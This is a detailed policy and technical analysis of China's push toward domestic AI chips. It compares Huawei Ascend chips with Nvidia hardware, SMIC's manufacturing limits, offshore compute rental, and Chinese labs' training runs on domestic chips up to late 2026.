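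Independence could help frontier AI by giving buyers a better bargaining position. Liu told Chu that Nvidia must now ease its restrictions on China or cut its prices. The restrictions are Washington's, so Nvidia can only cut prices, and a lab benefits only if Beijing lets it buy. Independence could also help if labs and chipmakers that design their products together eventually outperform labs that use imported chips. That would require domestic hardware to come close to the foreign frontier and Chinese labs to stay competitive in the meantime. Somala and Bye do not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, until after 2030. Huawei's main way around the lack of these machines is to stack processors vertically, and they expect the first Ascend chip that does so in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. On that timetable, independence would not produce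 better Chinese models than imported chips would have until well into the 2030s.

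## The case that chip supply and offshore computing matter more than the mandate

A third view is that domestic chip production and access to offshore computing, rather than the mandate, decide how much computing power Chinese labs have. People who think the mandate slows frontier AI and people who think it pays off later both assume that the mandate largely decides this. But Chinese factories can make only so many AI chips, however many customers Beijing sends them, and until November 2026 labs that ran short at home could rent Nvidia chips abroad. If this view is right, the mandate changes who gets the chips much more than how many there are.

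Nvidia's share of the Chinese market began falling well before the mandate, which supports this view. The company puts its share at 95% in 2022. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites a remark by Jensen Huang that it was down to 50% by May 2025. Beijing did not summon Nvidia over the H20 until the end of July. Officials may have privately discouraged purchases before then, but American controls can explain most of the fall on their own. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports an estimate of 55% for 2025 as a whole, from Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research.

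### Full factories

Huawei designs its AI chips but relies on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, to produce most of them. SMIC ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7% in the second, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that the figure was 98%, and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Another order from Beijing to buy domestic chips would only make that wait longer.

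The waiting times are better evidence than the capacity figure, which covers every silicon wafer that SMIC processes. Consumer electronics brought in about 41% of its wafer revenue that quarter, and smartphones another 14%. AI processors need SMIC's most advanced lines, which print circuits of the 7-nanometre class or finer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that these lines will handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, about an eighth of SMIC's total capacity after adjusting for wafer size. The AI-related orders that SMIC's managers describe are largely for the power, memory and controller chips that surround an AI processor. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026) reports that demand for those chips is still outgrowing capacity.

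Memory has been an even tighter limit. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million AI dies in 2025, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the Council on Foreign Relations reports. Huawei has since designed around the shortage. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, half of them a version called the 950PR that probably uses slower, more plentiful memory. It expects 430,000 to be older 910Cs, which use a stockpile of Samsung HBM and some smuggled supplies. Only about 240,000 would use the newest design and Chinese-made HBM, and the last 80,000 would use smuggled HBM. About a third of the year's chips would therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

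SMIC also can't easily increase its output. Since 2019 the Netherlands has kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC has to print fine circuits in repeated passes on older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of its 7-nanometre chips worked in 2025, against about 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. At those rates SMIC has to process nearly twice as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of good ones.

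These limits have gaps. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment and services in 2024. China's share of the Dutch company ASML's sales of older lithography machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Some factories have upgraded older machines with second-hand parts. China has bought much of its chipmaking capacity from foreign suppliers, so the US, Dutch and Japanese governments have a good deal of control over how fast that capacity can grow.

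### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Estimates put Huawei's 2026 output at between 1% and 4% of the American total, but they define that total differently. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee, cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that compares Huawei with all American production. The Council and Epoch AI compare it with Nvidia alone.

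| Source | Huawei in 2026 | Compared with | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feith, citing the Institute for Progress | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 6.89 million B300-equivalents from the United States | 1–2% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, middle case | 1 million chips | Nvidia, 6.75 million chips | Under 3% of processing power |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2 million chips | Nvidia, 6.75 million chips | About 4% of processing power |
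| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Nvidia, 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents | Under 4% |

When converted to the same unit, the Institute's and Epoch AI's estimates differ mainly over Huawei. By Epoch AI's numbers, a B300 is worth about 3.4 H100s, so the Institute's American total comes to roughly 23 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia. Epoch AI's 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei are about 260,000 B300s, well above the top of the Institute's range. A forecast that assumed every Ascend chip needs HBM would leave out the 950PR, which could account for some of the gap.

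Feith and the Council's Chris McGuire both want strict export controls, and a low estimate of Huawei's output helps their case. Epoch AI's higher central estimate still puts Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's output. All of these figures cover only Huawei. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every chip available to Chinese companies, Huawei accounts for a little over three-quarters of the computing power from Chinese-made chips. Adding the other Chinese chipmakers in that proportion would raise the highest estimate from about 4% to 5%.

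### Whether expansion will ease the shortage

The main reply to this is that China's chipmakers are expanding, and forecasters have underestimated them before. In December 2025 the Council treated 800,000 Huawei chips for that year as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. SemiAnalysis forecasts that SMIC's advanced lines will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and calls that conservative. Huawei is also building its own factories, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main memory maker, is starting to produce more HBM. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that China would be more than 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China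 AI Race*.

SMIC's management is more cautious. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told reporters in November 2026 that the industry expects a severe capacity crunch in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. He said AI memory supply might then roughly match demand, while computing chips could stay scarce (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Domestic toolmakers are also progressing, but the machine Ma describes is a dry lithography system. SMIC needs immersion machines for its finest circuits, and the House committee lists these among the equipment China cannot yet make.

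More memory would also not be enough for Huawei to catch Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives a gap of about 99 to one, which is why Epoch AI thinks Huawei could stay near 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM, even though Huawei's own output would grow a lot.

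China's chipmakers were already buying huge amounts of equipment in 2024, before Beijing's public measures began, and a year-long waiting list gives them plenty of reason to expand. Guaranteed customers may still be part of the reason these factories get built. If Zhao's dates are right, the mandate is unlikely to bring labs many additional domestic chips before the second half of 2028.

### Adding up a country's compute

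The supply argument is easiest to follow as a sum:

*usable compute = (domestic chips × their quality) + imported chips + chips rented abroad*

Smuggled chips count as imports, although no government permitted them. A domestic chip's quality here means how much of an H100's work it does in practice.

A mandate increases the supply of domestic chips only if buyers at home want fewer than the factories can make. If the factories are already at full capacity, barring imports reduces total computing power by the full amount barred, because no domestic chips replace them. For example, replacing the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong would take about a million more chips of the 910C's quality, which the factories could not make.

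ChinaTalk's count gives a rough idea of how large each term was early in 2026:

- Chinese-made chips: about 904,000 H100-equivalents
- Legal imports: about 460,000
- Smuggled chips: about 452,000
- Chips rented abroad: about 1,026,000

ChinaTalk estimates China's total compute at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of it from foreign chips. Its range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million, mostly because smuggling and rental are so hard to observe. ChinaTalk's separate demand-side analysis starts from the computing that Chinese models need and also arrives at about 2.8 million. Its author says it involves a lot of guesswork, so the match is only mildly reassuring. Feith cites a higher median for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, and calls that a third of China's compute. This implies a total of about 2 million, which is close to ChinaTalk's count without the rented chips.

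### What the withheld H200s would have added

The 600,000 H200s that Reuters found waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 allow a rough estimate of the mandate's effect. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the shipment was worth about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Before the American rule of that month, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies would have about a million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2026. Kok and colleagues report that Wang at Hutong Research thinks about 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power comes from data centres abroad. That would put the total at about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, so the shipment would have added around 18%.

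These inputs come from different sources, and the Institute and Hutong may not have counted the same data centres. The figure for the shipment's size comes from two unnamed people. With ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million instead, the gain is 21%, and across ChinaTalk's full range it is about 13% to 33%. The unit also ignores memory, where the H200 is better than the H100, so it understates how useful the shipment would have been for inference.

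Potential imports may have been larger than this. The US government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). If all of them had been H200s and had reached Chinese buyers, they would have added about 27% to the 3.3 million.

The mandate's critics are right to count the extra 18%, which is a lot of computing power, but offshore computing was larger and growing faster. The Institute projected that it would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, an increase of 1.8 million in one year, or three times the withheld shipment. On these numbers, an American rule that stopped the growth would deprive Chinese labs of more computing power than Beijing's refusal of the H200s did, even if it left their existing overseas capacity alone.

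### Why flagship training largely escaped

The mandate's strictest parts apply to state-funded data centres and to agencies that buy from official catalogues. Most frontier labs are private and could send their largest training runs abroad, where Chinese purchasing rules had little force. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres, and that ByteDance was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. A B200 is roughly as powerful as 2.5 H100s, so the ByteDance project had about nine times the computing power of the 10,000 or so H200s that several large companies each received at home.

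Chinese labs can probably use rented chips abroad for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data to and from China. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the delay matters little once the training data has arrived. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance also suggest that labs had found offshore training practical.

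Inference was easier than training to move to domestic chips, and the labs had reached that conclusion themselves. Five days before Beijing summoned Nvidia, Blablová and Rahman wrote that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's Ascend chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. When officials later asked companies to do much the same, they were partly confirming an existing plan, so the mandate affected inference less than the number of Ascend chips in use would suggest.

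The mandate could still affect labs by changing who gets scarce chips. When factories are at capacity, sending Ascend chips to state-funded data centres makes DeepSeek wait longer for its own. But if those data centres would otherwise have bought Nvidia chips from a limited supply, the mandate leaves more of those for private labs. It is unclear which effect is larger because there are no public figures on who received the chips.

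### After the American rule

The American rule on rented computing threatens the largest source of compute in ChinaTalk's count. Ho told Kok and colleagues that at least two makers of Nvidia-based servers had stopped delivering to South-East Asian buyers. Bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Ho expects startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent computing power from larger rivals that also need it.

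AsiaOne reports that as the large companies move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, Tencent may spend more with Enflame, while Huawei stays its largest domestic supplier. Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from its own unit, T-Head, and ByteDance plans to put more into its own designs and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. But AsiaOne's sources say domestic production can't keep up with demand, and they expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. One source expects Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027, and Alibaba has said it may lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. If Chinese factories could make enough chips, the companies could spend the money on domestic chips instead. Uncertainty about how Washington will enforce the rule probably explains some of the slowdown too.

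The rule also puts more pressure on those factories. AsiaOne reports that TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers and is steering the designers towards much older processes. Yicai Global reports that the Chinese designers Biren and Enflame say they are working with domestic suppliers. It also quotes an analyst who warns that even companies with enough orders may not know when they can get manufacturing capacity.

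The rule makes the mandate hurt labs more, because they can no longer easily rent chips to replace the imports Beijing refuses. But it also came just as shipments of Nvidia's H200s to China stopped, which leaves Beijing with fewer imports to refuse. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported the halt. The main exception is the chips in Hong Kong. If American licences still cover them, letting them in could increase the country's compute by roughly a fifth.

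How much the mandate matters in 2027 will depend partly on enforcement by Washington. About 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 are available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). Chinese companies' overseas capacity is around a ninth of that rentable total, spread over many operators in several countries. If they keep access to much of this overseas capacity, the largest training runs can continue abroad and the mandate will still mostly affect inference and state data centres. If they lose access, labs will have to train on what they can get at home, and Beijing's decisions about imports will affect their best models much more directly.

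## How much weaker the domestic chips are in practice

How much a lab loses by moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's depends on what it uses them for. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China, compares Huawei's Ascend chips with Nvidia's GB300, the B300 processor sold in racks of 72. In that comparison, Nvidia leads by a factor of about two on memory, three to five on raw arithmetic and inference, and eight to ten on large training runs.

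### Speed, memory and links

The main specifications are below, with computing speeds in PFLOPS (quadrillions of operations a second) and link speeds for traffic in one direction. Most of the Huawei figures come from a company keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), and much of the rest from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Speed at FP8 | Speed at FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link per chip | Chips on the fastest network |
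|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 2.0 | none | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | 8 |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | none (0.78 at FP16) | none | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | 384 |
| Ascend 950PR (2026) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | up to 8,192 |
| Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | up to 8,192 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 72 |

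FP16, FP8 and FP4 are formats that store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers take up less memory and a chip can multiply more of them each second, but they are less precise. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, which the 910C does not support. To run those models on the 910C, DeepSeek has had to convert them to INT8, a format for whole numbers. The 950 series added FP8, FP4 and Huawei's own eight-bit format, which Xu describes as almost as precise as FP16.

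Number formats also explain why the Council on Foreign Relations rates the 950 as less powerful than the older 910C, which it reads as a possible sign that Chinese factories are struggling. It uses total processing performance, the measure in the American export rules. This measure counts longer numbers for more, so the 910C gets about 12,500 points and the 950 about 8,000. But a lab that trains in FP8 gets more arithmetic from the 950, because the 910C has to use longer numbers. The gap with Nvidia also depends on the format, and is about five to one at FP8 and nearly seven to one at FP4.

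The gap in memory is smaller because memory has improved more slowly everywhere. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, with Huawei roughly four years behind, Nvidia's chips would have about seven times the arithmetic speed and 2.3 times the memory size and bandwidth, which is close to the real gaps between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's 950DT.

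A Chinese research firm rates the 950PR higher, between the H100 and the H200, according to TrendForce. That rating is hard to defend for most work because, although the chip has more memory than an H100, it has only half the FP8 speed and half the memory bandwidth.

### Four Huawei chips for one of Nvidia's

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors in July 2026, in remarks later leaked as a transcript, that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he counted as equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. He also argued that Huawei's systems could still replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*.

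Liang's four-to-one figure is about right for inference. Huawei is behind by a factor of about five on arithmetic speed, which mostly determines how fast a chip reads a prompt, and by a factor of about two on memory bandwidth, which mostly determines how fast it writes the answer, so the overall gap should fall between those factors. Cunningham's model of the two systems estimates that a GB300 has 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference performance of a 950DT, which makes Liang's figure slightly pessimistic.

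A cruder check gives a wider gap. In a SemiAnalysis test, a 72-chip Nvidia GB300 rack processed about 79 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion. Nvidia's rack therefore handled 3.7 to 5.7 times as many tokens per chip, but the test used settings and software that favoured Nvidia. The calculation published by 钛媒体 points the other way, with a gap of 2.7 to one against an unnamed rival.

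Software can change these ratios as much as hardware does, so an inference ratio holds only for a particular model and month. Epoch AI notes that the same GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that the output of Nvidia's older B200 on DeepSeek V4 rose from about 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt to nearly 500,000 in six weeks as its software improved.

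Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, though Huawei has not published a price. At those prices, the two chips give the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 gives 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar. Four Ascends would cost $80,000, twice as much as the B300 they replace. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that performance per dollar matters more than performance per chip where buyers can link chips into similar clusters. However, Chinese labs cannot buy as many chips as they want.

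### Why training suffers more

Training needs far more arithmetic than inference does, so Huawei's five-to-one disadvantage in arithmetic speed carries over almost fully to training. The rest of the training gap comes from the number of chips that must work together.

Chips that finish a training step early have to wait for the slowest one. This lowers utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that does useful work. Huawei has reported about 30% utilization for a carefully tuned run on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. Communication takes up more time as clusters grow, so 30% on a much larger cluster would be a good result.

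Using more chips to make up for slower ones also means losing more time to breakdowns. Suppose each chip, along with its server and cables, fails once in three years. A cluster of 50,000 then has about 46 failures a day, or one every 32 minutes. Each failure can stop the run until engineers or software isolate the fault and reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. If that takes 10 minutes, the cluster is productive about 76% of the time. If it takes 40 minutes, the cluster is productive about 44% of the time. A cluster of 10,000 faster chips with the same failure rate and 10-minute restarts would be productive about 94% of the time.

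DeepSeek reportedly gave up training its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 because of unstable performance, slow links between chips and the limits of Huawei's CANN software (Tom's Hardware, *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, citing the Financial Times). Epoch AI adds that no training run was completed even after Huawei sent its own engineers. Those attempts used the 910 series. The 950 has faster links and can run code in the style Nvidia's chips use, which should make it easier to move software across.

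### A 49-day run

A simple formula shows how these factors combine:

*training time = total FLOPs ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × productive share of time)*

Cunningham applies this kind of estimate to a model the size of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Moonshot has not said how much text it trained K3 on, so Cunningham uses the 35 trillion tokens that the delivery company Meituan disclosed for its LongCat model. The rule gives about 2.2×10^25 FLOPs, and Cunningham uses 2.4×10^25.

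The result is about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs. Cunningham does not give the peak speed per chip behind that figure, but the following inputs reproduce it:

- Total work: 2.4×10^25 FLOPs
- Chips: 50,000
- Peak speed: 0.5 PFLOPS per chip, half the 950DT's FP8 speed, which is what it should reach at FP16
- Utilization: 30%
- Productive share of time: 75%

Each chip then delivers 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.75, or about 0.11 PFLOPS, and the whole cluster about 5.6×10^18 operations a second. Dividing the total work by that speed gives 4.3 million seconds, or 49 days. Changing only the last two inputs moves the answer a lot:

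| Utilization | Productive share | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 75% | 33 |
| 30% | 75% | 49 |
| 20% | 75% | 74 |
| 30% | 40% | 93 |
| 20% | 40% | 139 |

Cunningham's own range is 33 to 146 days. Huawei says it has raised utilization by half and cut daily training failures by 70%, but it doesn't give the starting figure for either. If utilization started at 30%, that increase would give the 45% in the table's first row. The number format matters just as much. A run that used FP8 throughout at the same utilization would take about 25 days.

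Cunningham estimates that 50,000 GB300s could theoretically finish the same run in about five days. Each would have to deliver about 1.1 PFLOPS, or 44% of its FP16 peak of 2.5 PFLOPS, while the Ascends deliver 22.5% of theirs. The nearly tenfold gap is therefore a fivefold difference in raw speed multiplied by a twofold difference in how much of that speed the cluster uses. Better software and fewer failures can close only the second part, which limits how much learning from demanding users can help with training until the chips improve. The gap is smaller if real Nvidia clusters waste more time than the estimate assumes.

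Liang's ratio therefore overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in training. If it takes eight to ten of them to match one GB300, DeepSeek's 16,000 chips would do the work of only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

The H200, which is about as fast as an H100, is the fairer comparison for judging Beijing's mandate. If an H200 cluster also delivered 44% of its peak, 50,000 H200s would finish the run in about 13 days. On these figures, a lab that has to use 950DTs would need nearly four times as long as one using H200s and about ten times as long as one renting GB300s abroad.

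A five-week delay to one run would hardly hold up a lab that releases a flagship model every six months. But final runs use only a minority of a lab's research compute, and many of the earlier experiments are also training runs. Cunningham estimates that a whole K3-sized programme would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. The low end is about a sixth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

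### Linking thousands of chips

Huawei links many weaker chips into SuperPoDs, also called supernodes, whose fast network lets software treat the chips as a single machine. Its CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its 910C chips, reaches 300 PFLOPS. That is about 1.7 times as much as a 72-chip Nvidia Blackwell rack, but it takes more than five times as many chips. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, SemiAnalysis judged the system more advanced than Nvidia's GB200 rack on some measures.

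The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is much larger, with up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the system Nvidia planned for late 2026. That Nvidia system has 72 next-generation Rubin chips, so by Huawei's own figures, one Rubin chip matches about 17 Ascend 950DTs. A full SuperPoD is about as fast at FP8 as 23 GB300 racks.

The network inside a SuperPoD is also less uniform than Nvidia's. In a GB300 rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't do this for 8,192 chips. Huawei groups 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a block of 1,024 chips, and eight blocks in a SuperPoD. Neighbouring chips have the best connections, while traffic between blocks shares links that can become congested. The specified 1 TB/s is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and data may reach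 a distant chip more slowly. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much more slowly.

Network speed per chip falls ninefold once traffic leaves an Nvidia rack. A model that spreads its work over thousands of chips might therefore run better on Huawei's network, if engineers can keep most of the heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Models like K3, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the model, suit Huawei's design fairly well because their messages are very small.

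The extra chips need more electricity. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend 910Cs in 384-chip systems draw about 23 megawatts. Shan and colleagues allow 2.17 kilowatts for each B200, including cooling and other overheads, so the 4,000 Nvidia chips in Liang's comparison would need under 9 megawatts. The 950DT is much more efficient than the 910C, and Cunningham puts its energy use per token at about the same as a GB300's. If so, a 950DT draws about a third of a GB300's power while doing a third of its inference work. In training it does only an eighth to a tenth of the work, so if its power draw is the same as in inference, a run would use roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times as much electricity as on GB300s.

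Huawei's full Atlas 950 SuperPoD fills 160 cabinets, 32 of which hold only communications equipment. Copper cables can reach across two cabinets at most, so Huawei uses optical links for longer connections. Optical parts use more power and fail more often than copper ones, although Xu says Huawei has made its optical links 100 times more reliable. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing racks of 72 chips, and a system with over 100 times as many is likely to be harder to build and maintain.

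Engineers have to split a model so that the chips that exchange the most data are close together, then change the split when the model changes. Meituan divided its LongCat run across chips in six different ways. A lab with fewer, faster chips can skip much of that work.

Customers have tested the smaller systems far more than the large one. By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C supernodes, up from about 300 a year earlier (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). It began selling cloud access to Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September (TechNode, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*, 2026). But the system it prepared for an October industry conference in Jinan had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the maximum (ChinaTechNews, *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic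 Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks*, 2026). The first cluster built on the 950DT started work only in mid-November and serves customers abroad (ServerNews, *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, 2026). Estimates of how the 950DT trains large models, including the 49-day figure, therefore rest on older Ascend chips and on modelling.

### The next chips

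In 2025 Xu promised the Ascend 960, with twice the computing power of the 950, for the last quarter of 2027. A year later Huawei moved it up by nine months (Cooter, 2026, *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*). The training version, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s (ServerNews, 2026, *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти*). Huawei says the accompanying supernode will be able to train models with up to 10 trillion parameters. The supernode will use near-packaged optics, which put the parts that turn electrical signals into light next to the processor (Li, 2026, *Huawei Connect 2026*).

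If Huawei delivers on that plan, the 960DT will have as much memory as a B300 and slightly more bandwidth. But unless Huawei has raised the 2 PFLOPS at FP8 that Xu announced, the chip will do arithmetic only as fast as the H100 from 2022, or about 40% as fast as a B300. It could then come close to the B300 for inference while staying well behind in training.

Nvidia is also improving its chips. Rubin has 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than twice the 960DT's, and by Xu's earlier comparison is about eight times as fast in FP8. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Ascend chip to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

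## What Chinese labs have built on domestic chips

By December 2026, Meituan and China Telecom had each trained a large language model from start to finish on Chinese chips. The labs with the country's strongest models still appeared to use Nvidia chips for their biggest training runs.

Company announcements often blur the difference between training a model on domestic chips and running it on them. Press accounts of the move to domestic chips, including *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times, mention MiniMax's M4, released in December 2026. But at the launch, MiniMax and Huawei described only getting the finished model to run on Ascend. The table covers only cases where a lab used domestic chips for some of the training, tried to, or plans to.

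| Model | Who trained it | Stage on domestic chips | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 (2025, abandoned) | DeepSeek | Training, not completed | Ascend 910 series, number unknown |
| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | Meituan | All | More than 50,000, probably Ascend 910B |
| LongCat-2.5 (November 2026) | Meituan | All | Domestic chips with under 80 GB of memory |
| Xing4.1-Preview (late 2026) | China Telecom | All | 8,192 Ascend 910C |
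| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Pre-training | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (June 2026) | Huawei and three Shenzhen institutes | Post-training | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C |
| V5 (planned for 2027) | DeepSeek | Main training | Ascend 950 |

### DeepSeek's failed run

DeepSeek trained its R1 model on about 50,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese authorities reportedly persuaded DeepSeek to switch to Huawei's Ascend 910 series for R2, the planned successor. Training R2 on the Ascend chips never succeeded, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference.

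This is the clearest known case of the mandate, rather than American controls, putting a leading lab's main training run on domestic chips. DeepSeek already had the Nvidia chips, so Washington was not stopping it from using them. DeepSeek has never confirmed the account. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek may have started working with Huawei's software only that spring, which would have left it little time to move its code. If so, the failure is better evidence of the problems with a rushed switch than of what Ascend chips can do with a year of preparation. DeepSeek did not release V4, its next generation, until April 2026, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the wait the failed run caused.

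### Meituan's LongCat

The food-delivery company Meituan carried out the largest known training run on Chinese chips. It released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026 and said it had trained the model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese processors (The Standard, *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*). Meituan did not name the supplier, but it said it had used Huawei's communication library, which passes data between Ascend chips (Shen, 2026, *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*).

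Meituan also said that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB, and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham infers that the chip was the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB, or something similar from another Chinese maker, because the 910C and the 950 series both have too much memory to fit that description.

LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, but like Kimi K3 it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small fraction of them for each token. The number used averages about 48 billion and ranges from 33 billion to 56 billion, depending on the token's difficulty. Applying the rule of thumb used for K3 to that average gives about 1.0×10^25 FLOPs for training on Meituan's 35 trillion tokens.

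Cunningham estimates that the run took about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. Meituan has not published the duration, but its reported training speed gives a similar figure. The team reached a steady speed of more than a trillion tokens a day, according to 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*. At exactly a trillion a day, the 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days, plus any stoppages. Cunningham's estimate relies on the 30% utilization that Huawei reported for a much smaller cluster.

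Meituan changed both the model and the training system to suit the hardware:

- **Attention.** LongCat-2.0 looks closely at only a selection of the earlier words in a long text. It picks many of these in continuous stretches, because a chip reads memory faster in sequence than in scattered pieces. At inference, one round of selection also serves two layers of the model.
- **A lookup table.** About 135 billion of the parameters store common sequences of tokens, so the model can look up some patterns instead of calculating them. No single chip could hold a table that large, and Meituan wrote its own method for spreading it across the cluster.
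- **Network layout.** Meituan grouped the chips in superpods of up to 48 machines. It says this raised pre-training speed by about 30%.
- **Error checking.** The team made its calculations exactly repeatable, so that it could compare results bit by bit and catch chips that were silently producing wrong numbers.

Meituan says in its *LongCat-2.0* release notes that a failed run never forced it to return to an earlier version of the model. 杨 credits Meituan's team with the gains in utilization and reliability that Cunningham attributes to Huawei.

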